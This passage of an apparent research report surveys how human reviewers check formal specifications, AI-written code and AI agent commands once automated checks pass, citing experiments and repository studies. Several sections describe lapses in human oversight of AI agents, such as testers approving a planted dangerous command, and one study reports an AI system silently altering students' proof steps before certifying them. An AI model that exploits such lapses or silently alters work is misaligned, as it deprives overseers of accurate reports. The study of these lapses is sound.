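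Adding a second reviewer looks less promising. Another study in Skitka's report compared two-person crews with people working alone, and varied their training and whether they were prompted to verify the aid's output. In the version that Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues published in 2000, crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid didn't flag, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed unflagged events. Missing an unflagged event is more like leaving a definition unread, because nothing on the screen is wrong and the reviewer has to go and look.

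### Rare errors

A certificate also changes how often a reviewer finds an error. Under the error rates assumed in the earlier model, 15% of outputs contain an error before certificates and 5% do afterwards.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

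It's unclear how far these results apply to a reviewer who spends an hour on a page of definitions. Some misses in such experiments are slips by people used to pressing the "nothing there" key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer, and a referee has weeks to correct theirs.

Still, reviewers who don't trust the certificate at all could lapse because errors are rare. A reviewer who has found nothing in the last fifty files may stop expecting to find anything. Whether this happens depends on what the reviewer thinks the job is. Someone who reads for "anything wrong" will find errors a third as often as before, while someone who reads specifically for faulty statements will find them about as often as before.

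### Whether trust spreads

These experiments don't settle the main question about certificates, which is whether people who sensibly stop rechecking the proof also stop checking what the kernel never examined.

The best evidence against this comes from the life-support experiment. Missed alarms led students to watch the system more closely in quiet periods, but not to check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same group that found the reverse pattern. After seeing false diagnoses, students checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, students treated the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. A reviewer who could do the same would trust the kernel's check of the proof and stay suspicious of the statement.

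But the study had only 23 students, so finding no difference between groups is weak evidence that none exists, and other experiments suggest that one does. According to *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, operators with several aids treat them as one entity, so one unreliable aid lowers trust in the aids near it. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call it unresolved whether, for example, a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses trust in that feature alone or in all the car's automated features.

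All of these studies test how far distrust spreads after a failure, whereas a certificate starts with a success. If people really do form a single impression of the whole, a flawless kernel should raise their opinion of a doubtful statement, much as a bad aid lowers their opinion of a good one. That is a plausible guess, but these experiments didn't test it.

Laboratory aids also differ from kernels in that they cover every function, well or badly, whereas a kernel doesn't assess fidelity at all. The students in Skitka's study who missed events the aid failed to announce had some excuse, because the aid had announced many other events of the same kind and its silence normally meant that all was well. A kernel's silence is no evidence about fidelity. Whether reviewers treat it as good news probably depends on whether they know what a kernel does, which they can't learn from the word "verified".

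### Reviewers of AI-written code

Experiments on people who review AI-written code are closer to the real task, but the labels in them show who wrote the code, not whether anything has checked it.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. Humans had written all the code, but the experimenters labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

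The label made people look longer. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. But the length of their eye movements, the usual sign of whether someone is reading line by line or skimming, didn't change. Many participants said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they hadn't. The experimenters planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

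The most relevant result is that 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of those treated it at least partly as a requirement, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. The experimenters hadn't asked for this fidelity check, and most participants didn't do it. The finding suggests that some reviewers will compare a result with its purpose if the purpose is on the screen next to it.

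Khojah and colleagues also mention an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and others, in which reviewers moved their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. This shift could be an early form of either outcome. Tests describe what the code should do, so reading them critically is close to reading a specification, but a reviewer may only check that they passed. One engineer in Khojah's study described glancing at code for anything absurd and otherwise relying on the tests.

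Surveys suggest that AI authorship affects how people check more than how much they check. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported using about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-written changes as in human-written ones, but relying less on trust and explanations for the AI-written ones. They commonly compared the code with its requirements in both cases, with no significant difference between the two.

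*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, while 73% said they ran it and checked the output. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read carefully reported accepting such code less often (a correlation of −0.53), but both measures were self-reported, and the eye-tracking results give good reason to doubt that people know their own reading habits well.

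*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes how 22 professional data analysts checked analyses produced by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and when something looked off, they considered whether the result made sense. With a certificate, the procedure looks sound every time. A reviewer who waits for an odd procedure before thinking about the result may therefore never check whether it makes sense, and may come to trust it without deciding to.

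The same paper describes a possible remedy. In other experiments, people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to work on the problem before they saw the answer, although this took more effort. Lean's comparator tool has a similar effect if a person writes the challenge file containing the statement, but not if the AI system also writes that file.

According to *Waypoint* (2026), studies have found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it is correct, while links to sources can help them judge better. Many certified results come with an English summary of the theorem. If the finding applies to these summaries, a fluent one will make reviewers more likely to accept the theorem statement whether or not it is faithful.

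### Proof steps marked as verified

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a reviewer with a certificate. It describes a system that lets students in a university linear algebra course write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. AI models translate each step into Lean, try to prove it, and translate the Lean version back into English. If the proof succeeds, the step gets a green mark. The students didn't know enough Lean to write a proof in it, so they had to judge whether the English version still said what they meant.

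The researchers watched 23 students work for an hour and a half each, and experts judged every step. The Lean translation was unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps but for almost a fifth of the incorrect ones. Often the student had made a slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that kept the Lean version from compiling. The AI system repaired the slip without notice and verified the repaired step, so the student got a green mark for something they hadn't written.

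Students were good at spotting unfaithful steps and agreed with the experts on 83% of them. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake because the verified version looked different from what they had written. In three cases they missed an unfaithful step, usually because it was green. They looked first at the gray steps, which had error messages, and often didn't check the green ones until they had finished everything else.

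A verdict of "verified" didn't immediately persuade students who had doubted their proof, but their confidence rose substantially once they had checked that each step matched what they meant. This is consistent with a shift in what people check. However, 20 of the 23 students said it was useful to know that Lean code existed behind the feedback, though reading it told them nothing else they needed, and one said that knowing it was there increased their trust. One of the other three read the comments in the code and found that a verified step held only because both sides were zero.

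The 83% is probably too optimistic for reviewers in other settings. These students were checking translations of their own proofs, so they knew the intended meaning of each step, whereas a referee has to work it out from someone else's paper. After each round, the researchers asked the students whether every translation was right, and the software required them to confirm each one before submitting. The study also had no comparison group without green marks, so it can't show whether the marks reduced attention or only directed it to the gray steps first.

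In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-written study materials labelled as verified by an expert. Their accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking, and that their trust was in a person they knew from tutorials. The paper warns that as the volume of material grows, such a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become less careful. A kernel's checking doesn't degrade with volume, so the part of a "verified" label that rests on it stays reliable. But if the label also implies that a person has approved the statement, that person's review can become less careful without any visible change in the label.

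No published experiment appears to have given reviewers the same work with and without a machine-checked proof and compared how they reviewed the statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes software that identifies the parts of a Lean project a person needs to read. It reports how much shorter the list becomes, but nobody has yet measured whether people finish sooner.

A simple experiment could test this. Reviewers would receive papers or programs with planted errors in the statements, and a random half would be told that a kernel had accepted the proofs. Both halves would need the same error rate, so that rarer errors couldn't explain a difference in the results. The time reviewers spent on the statements and the number of planted errors they found would show whether the certificate led them to shift their attention to the statements or to check them less carefully. A third group could see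 the certificate with a plain list of what the kernel had not checked. If this group did better than the one with only the certificate, misunderstanding of what the certificate covers would be part of the problem, and it would be easy to correct.

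## Experiments on whether people can check a formal specification

A reviewer who focuses on the specification rather than the proof still has to recognize when the specification is wrong, and the verifier can't help with that. *claimcheck* (2026) includes a set of specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All the specifications that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

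Since 2022, several groups have tested how well people can check formal specifications. They showed participants short specifications, some of them incorrect, and counted the correct judgments. The results were mostly poor. In two of the experiments, participants did worst on the incorrect specifications, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

### Rules for a robot

Many robotics papers assume that people can check a robot's behavior by reading its formal specification. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made a claim of this kind, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore tested it on 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods.

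Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. The robot could follow any plan that met the specification. Participants had to decide whether every such plan would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. They were right more than half the time on valid specifications, but less than half the time on specifications that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one.

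That habit would explain how a reviewer could approve a specification that allows an arbiter to never grant anything. The reviewer pictures a sensible arbiter, sees that it meets the specification, and doesn't ask whether useless circuits also meet it.

### "Exactly once"

Linear temporal logic is a simpler relative of the language in that experiment, and engineers have used it for decades to specify hardware and software. It uses a few operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "after" (meaning "at the next step"), to describe a sequence of steps. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread it. The research began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk and nobody in the partly expert audience noticed.

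In one of their questions, people had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A typical wrong answer was

`eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`

The formula means that at some point the light is on, and from the next step onward it stays off forever. It places no condition on earlier steps, although it is easy to read it as "exactly once". If the light goes on, off, on, and then off for good, the third step satisfies the formula even though the light has been on twice. If "Red" stood for charging a customer's card, a system could charge the card five times and still have a valid proof that it met this specification.

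A correct version is `(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))`, which keeps the light off until its only appearance. This version can be misread in a different way. In everyday English, someone can wait until the bus comes even if it never does. In this logic, "x until y" guarantees that y eventually happens, so the light must come on. Half of a class of 57 students missed that guarantee, as did nine of 11 students in a later group and two of 29 researchers. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, in which x has to stop being true when y begins.

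*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found the "exactly once" mistake in 14 more people. By the paper's counts, four of them belonged to a group recruited through a research symposium on temporal logic. Each person in that group received two of the five writing questions at random, so only about ten would have received the relevant question.

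The follow-up also contains a vacuous specification that some readers mistook for a meaningful one. The formula required that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. In the version of the logic for finite sequences, once the light came on, it would have to come on again every two steps, and the sequence could never end. Only sequences in which the light never comes on therefore satisfy the formula. Respondents missed this in seven answers, including one from the symposium group. One respondent wrote that the sequence must have at least three states.

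The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The question sets differed, so small differences between groups mean little.

| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
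| 24 students new to temporal logic | 39% | 63% |

Every group did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which is mildly encouraging for reviewers. But a reviewer also has to compare the description of a formula with what somebody wanted, and a reviewer who shares the writer's misconception will approve the resulting mistake.

### Assertions about Python functions

Temporal logic is unfamiliar to most programmers, so its notation might explain people's mistakes in checking it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used ordinary Python instead in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Their 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, read short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks the function's result. They judged whether each assertion was right.

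Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They took 97 seconds on average to approve an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

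Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected any correct result. Such an assertion is too strong, like the Fermat statement that allowed zero, and a failed proof would usually expose it. Assertions that are too weak are more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion checks nothing when the function returns "false", so a program that always returns "false" would pass.

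The experiment provides less evidence about weak assertions. Participants rated how completely each assertion captured the function, and for correct assertions their ratings correlated at 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but so low a correlation suggests that any such sense is weak.

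If reviewers caught all kinds of statement error at the 49% rate, however, instead of the 80% used for a successful shift in this report's earlier model, more errors would be left in certified work. They would rise from 1% to about 2.6% of outputs if one statement in twenty starts out wrong, and from 4% to about 10% if one in five does. Both higher figures are still well below those for a complete lapse.

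False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. Participants also rejected 26% of the correct assertions. If one specification in twenty is wrong, a reviewer with these rates raises about ten false alarms for each real error caught, and colleagues may start ignoring the warnings after the first few.

### Experience and confidence

Experience didn't reliably improve accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28) in the capture-the-flag experiment, and programming experience didn't predict accuracy in the Python one, even when it included writing assertions. In Greenman's study, however, researchers made fewer errors than students, so knowing the language well helps somewhat.

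Siu and colleagues also describe older studies of Z, a specification language. Rick Vinter found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on habits from everyday language instead of logic, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a later study, students in a verification class interpreted 89% of the symbols correctly but only 63% of the incomplete operations. So a reader can know the notation and still miss what a specification leaves open. Vinter's result suggests that familiar names can mislead, since a reader who sees `FermatsLastTheorem` at the top of a definition already has a meaning in mind.

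Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right in these experiments. Kaufman and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people unfamiliar with formal methods were very slightly more confident when they were right. Those familiar with them were highly confident either way, so a project manager can't identify doubtful specifications by asking an expert how sure they are.

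Siu and colleagues suggest that formal methods experts have more practice constructing rules than breaking them, and that training in auditing might help more. This is plausible but untested. One participant in a later experiment tried a version of auditing unprompted, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether the rules would let it.

### What improved accuracy

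Translating specifications into English helped little in these experiments. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. Comments explaining the Python assertions did not improve accuracy overall either. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% when there was no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were nevertheless more confident with the incomplete comment.

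The students in the LeanSide study did much better with English translations, but they were comparing each translation with a sentence they had just written. English can show readers which conditions are present, but it doesn't help them much to work out which unwanted behaviors those conditions still allow.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people do that work. Their 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Before answering, some had to draw routes for the robot that obeyed the specification, and they needed three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". Accuracy was 66% for those who drew routes, 67% for those who also got feedback on whether their routes obeyed the specification, and 62% for those who did neither. These differences could easily be chance, and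 drawing routes increased the time from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The figures leave out eight people who gave up.

The requirement may have encouraged people to look for confirmation instead of errors. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed it. Three winning routes are easy to find under many invalid specifications, and people can mistake them for evidence that the specification is valid.

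People did better when they were given an explained counterexample. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 13 participants at the engineering company Bosch had to find the inconsistent specifications in a design. Four found them all using the verifier's raw output, while nine did so using a counterexample with an explanation that put the formulas into near-English and highlighted the conflicting parts. According to *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), the same people did both tasks in that order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

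The verifier produces that kind of counterexample only when it finds a conflict, so it produces none for a certified program. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which avoids this problem by comparing several candidate programs written by an AI model. TiCoder looks for an input on which the programs disagree and asks the developer whether a particular output is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that 15 professional developers in a study judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and with less mental effort.

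One of TiCoder's sample questions is whether the shared elements of two lists should include repeats. Kaufman and colleagues found that 90% of their participants missed this point when it was expressed in an assertion. In their think-aloud sessions, programmers mostly used counterexamples to confirm suspicions they already had. A tool that presents the deciding case helps reviewers who have no such suspicion.

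A developer who answers one of TiCoder's questions wrongly eliminates every correct program, and if all the candidates share a misunderstanding, they won't disagree, so the questions won't reveal it. The study also measured judgments of code, so the benefit for formal specifications is still a guess. Some support comes from research on Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. *Right or Wrong* (2024) mentions one study in which beginners better understood what a constraint should capture if they first saw a few valid and invalid scenarios, and another in which users struggled to correct constraints using only pictures of scenarios.

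An AI system could also ask clarifying questions before anyone writes the specification. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested this on 189 Lean tasks in *Eliciting Specifications*. Measured accuracy fell somewhat when the same model asked the questions and wrote the Lean, and rose when a different model wrote the Lean. A simulated developer answered the questions, so it isn't known how people would fare.

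### From short formulas to long definitions

Professional reviewers have some advantages over these participants. Participants spent about two minutes on each assertion in the Python experiment and two to four minutes on each specification in the route-drawing one, while a referee can take days, look things up and ask a colleague. Professional reviewers also usually know the subject and have more to lose than a few dollars of bonus pay. Temporal logic users can also run tools that generate examples, but Greenman and colleagues didn't provide these tools.

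Other differences suggest that reviewers would do worse in practice. The experimenters stated the intended behavior exactly, as the rules of a game or a description of a function, whereas a reviewer often has to work out what people wanted. In the capture-the-flag and Python experiments, half of the specifications were wrong, and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

The effect of length is the largest unknown. Neither experiment with robots found that longer specifications were significantly harder, but the longest had 97 symbols, so the results can't predict how people would do with the 10,000 lines of definitions behind the proposed Hodge conjecture statement. An expert would presumably read those lines one definition at a time, and small misreadings could add up. If a reader had a 98% chance of understanding each of 50 definitions, independently of the others, the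 chance of understanding them all would be about 36%. These numbers are invented, and real definitions often help to explain one another, so misreadings may not be independent.

Researchers have more often studied how people write Lean and Dafny than how they review it. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) followed seven people as they wrote Lean statements and proofs with and without AI tools. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote Dafny specifications. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned comparison of how well readers understand the same five specifications in Lean, in another formal language and in ordinary mathematical notation, but has no results yet.

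The best evidence that experts can check formal specifications comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on AI-written program specifications. One of its authors, who had experience with Lean, reviewed all 300 problems in a test set and found 21 of the 22 that turned out to contain errors. Fourteen of the errors were in specifications. For nine of those, someone had already proved a theorem about the wrong specification, and only the review exposed the mistake. Conditions were close to ideal, because the reviewer was looking for errors in their own project. The count also excludes errors that both the reviewer and the proofs missed, so the true catch rate could be lower.

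## Records of how reviewers behave once automated checks pass

Software teams automated part of the reviewer's job long before AI wrote proofs. Under continuous integration (CI), a server runs a project's tests on every proposed change and shows reviewers whether the change passed. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) write in *The silent helper* that one might expect reviewers to shift their attention to harder questions about quality, because they no longer have to check what the tests check.

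Cassee and colleagues studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis-CI, then the site's most popular CI service. The paper's accompanying code, *code_reviews*, selects projects with more than 1,000 comments and fits regression discontinuity models, which estimate the trends before and after adoption and any jump between them.

After projects adopted continuous integration (CI), people discussed pull requests less. Fewer revisions did not explain the drop, so Cassee and colleagues conclude that developers did the same amount of work with less communication. This fits the idea that CI saves effort, because authors can see a failed test and fix the problem before a reviewer has to comment on it. But the drop would look the same if reviewers had also stopped asking whether a change was a good idea, and comment counts don't show which errors got through.

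These records apply to certificates only by analogy, because a passed test is much weaker than a proof. Tests run a program on chosen inputs, and the program can still fail on others, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. A reviewer who stops looking for logic errors once the tests pass therefore takes a risk that a reviewer of certified code does not. The analogy works better for the rest of the review, since in both cases somebody still has to judge whether the change does what people wanted.

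The effects of review bots, which comment on pull requests automatically, are similarly hard to interpret. Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) discusses a study by Mairieli Wessel and colleagues, who found that developers communicated less after their projects adopted such bots. According to the review, comments may fall simply because pull requests merge faster, and the researchers couldn't see email or chat.

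Some developers say that continuous integration (CI) shifted their attention during code review, but few bring it up. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) sorts 578 statements by developers about how CI affects code review. In 25 of them, developers mention better focus, for example on logic, security or design. In 139 they mention automation itself, and in 87 they deny that CI has any influence.

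One developer in that survey wrote that "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analyzed 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review after a build passed. This seems to contradict Cassee's result, but the developer's habit may explain it. If reviewers wait for the tests, they will join after a pass even if they then say less than they used to.

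### Whether reviewers turn to the tests

Tests are the nearest thing most programs have to a specification, so if automation shifted reviewers' attention, they should spend more effort on whether the tests check the right things. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift by comparing reviews in six large open-source projects from before and after each adopted GitHub's own CI service.

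Reviewers already paid less attention to test files than to production files (the program itself). When a pull request changed both, 36% of the production files and 27% of the test files drew comments. An earlier study by Spadini and others had found that test files were just as prone to defects.

Across all six projects, adoption made no statistically significant difference to the balance of comments between production and test files. When Sun and colleagues left out VSCode, where only 236 of reviewers' 24,796 comments were on test files, the odds of a comment on a production file rose by about 39% relative to a test file. VSCode is clearly unusual, but this result is fragile because it appears only when one of the six projects is removed.

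Reviewers in Pandas and Spark had an established habit of reviewing tests, but their comments on test files dropped when the projects adopted GitHub Actions, and in Spark they kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the typical test file drew almost no comments before or after adoption, so the number had little room to fall. Travis-CI was already popular when GitHub Actions appeared in 2019, so some projects may have been switching services rather than automating their tests for the first time.

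Sun and colleagues also read 770 comments on test files, half from before adoption and half from after. Only about 42 concerned defects, and two-thirds of those came from before adoption. This category consists largely of warnings that a test might fail, which running it in CI shows anyway, so the drop doesn't look like a lapse. The overall mix of topics didn't change significantly. Reviewers also didn't start with the tests more often, as about a quarter of first comments were on test files in both periods.

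This is some evidence of a lapse in two projects and no evidence of a shift in any. A reviewer can read a test carefully and have nothing to say about it, but a real increase in scrutiny would probably produce more comments.

### Pull requests written by AI

Much of the recent data on AI-written code comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five AI coding agents. It includes detailed review records for 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

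Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of these 33,596. Only AI agents had commented on another 22.7%, and humans took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. Separating the two kinds of reviewer matters because, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out, comments by bots can make human review look more thorough than it is.

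Duma and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects and found that humans took part in both about equally often, though they did different things in each. The 15.9% therefore doesn't show neglect of AI-written code in particular.

| In the same projects | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
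| Pull requests that only humans reviewed | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that instructed an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Someone might comment "fix lint failure" to have an agent fix an error reported by an automated style checker. The record doesn't show whether that person read the code closely or only saw that the check had failed. It also doesn't show people who read a change and approved it without commenting.

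The figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses the same collection but includes only closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Of these 11,048 pull requests, maintainers merged 6,774, and 1,249 had no human comments. Even if maintainers merged all 1,249, those would make up only about 18% of the merged changes. So most AI-written changes that popular projects accept get a human comment, though it may be a simple thank-you.

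Human review looks thinnest where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research. The typical gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests was 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. When people operated fleets of agents, another human formally reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, and only 3–7% had any human comments on specific lines.

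The same paper reports fewer human comments per line for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. It interprets this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But longer changes would also lower the number of comments per line, even if reviewers worked as hard as before.

### Approval over time

Seeing whether reviewers relax as they get used to an agent requires following the same people over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first tenth and the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue longer.

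Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents' code was good, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had begun approving by habit. They favor habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

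That reasoning is weak. Reviewers have to explain requests for changes but can approve without comment, so comments tend to fall when approvals rise, whatever the cause. All four main agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that the wording associated with useful comments, such as specific and actionable suggestions, didn't change over time when an AI agent had written the code, though wording is a crude guide to how closely a reviewer read it.

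*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than human reviewers did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. But developers reverted or had to fix merged changes at about the same rate as before.

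This is the best evidence in these records that reduced review can save effort without causing damage. Less review per change can still mean more review in total. If output doubles, 68% of the new total is about one and a half times as many changes as 89% of the old total, and He and colleagues found that each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. These reviewers were overloaded, which is a different problem from becoming complacent because automated checks passed.

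Flat error rates are only partly reassuring. With twice as many changes, the same rate means twice as many reversals and repairs. AI reviewers may have caught some of what people missed, so the result alone doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. Developers also reverse a change when it visibly breaks something. Certificates and reversal counts can both miss a feature that works but isn't what the customer asked for, and it may stay in place for years.

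*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similarly ambiguous study by Rahman and Shihab. Developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the modifications to agent-written code were corrections. The lower modification rate could mean that the code was good or that nobody was maintaining it. The larger share of corrections doesn't establish that agent-written code needed more corrections overall, because it was modified less often.

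### Commands and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't a lapse in itself. To find out what people do with a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to let an automated filter approve commands by default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working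 on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and are much more critical of plans than of commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so judging it is closer to reviewing a specification than approving a command is. This is the most encouraging figure in these records for a shift in reviewers' effort from commands to plans, as it shows that people who readily approve commands can still object to the purpose behind them. But it doesn't show that such a shift happened, since users may always have been this demanding about plans. Some rejections may also come from users who changed their minds or wanted more detail.

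According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

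The rise in interruptions could reflect a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble, but it could also occur if people objected exactly as often as before. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, but once they switch approvals off, they have to interrupt it. In the study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted, Anthropic also cautions that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users setting the product up the way they like it, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

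## Hardware verification: proofs that passed for the wrong reason

Chip makers have long relied on formal proofs because they can't easily correct a chip after making it. Intel has concentrated on proofs of arithmetic circuits since 1994, when its Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers wrongly, according to slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Engineers learned that a proof could succeed because they had set out to prove the wrong statement, and they developed ways to catch this. Their experience is evidence on whether people examine the formal statement when a machine checks the inferences.

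### A pass that means nothing

Much hardware verification uses model checking. A digital circuit stores its state in memory cells, and at each clock tick the current state and the inputs determine the next state. An engineer writes a property, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and the model checker checks whether any sequence of inputs could make the circuit violate it. If so, the tool prints a counterexample listing the inputs and states that lead to the violation. Otherwise it reports that the property passes. Many tools don't produce a proof that a second program could check, so a pass is often weaker than a certificate.

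Engineers usually check one block of a chip at a time and describe the rest of the chip through assumptions about the block's inputs. Without these assumptions, the verification tool would produce counterexamples that depend on inputs the neighboring blocks never send. When engineers get such a counterexample, they add an assumption to exclude it and run the tool again.

Suppose the block is an arbiter. One assumption, which is correct, is that other components send requests only while a signal called `ready` is on. A second assumption, left over from a check of the start-up sequence, keeps `ready` off. Each looks sensible alone, but together they rule out all requests. The property about requests and grants then passes, as it would even for an arbiter whose grant wire is permanently off. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The property itself is fine, so to catch the problem the reviewer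 would have to read the assumptions together and notice what they exclude.

A milder case is harder to spot. If an assumption states that two components never send requests at the same moment, the proof still covers single requests, which the arbiter does grant, but it leaves out the conflicts the arbiter was built to resolve. An assumption over-constrains the design when it excludes behavior that can really happen.

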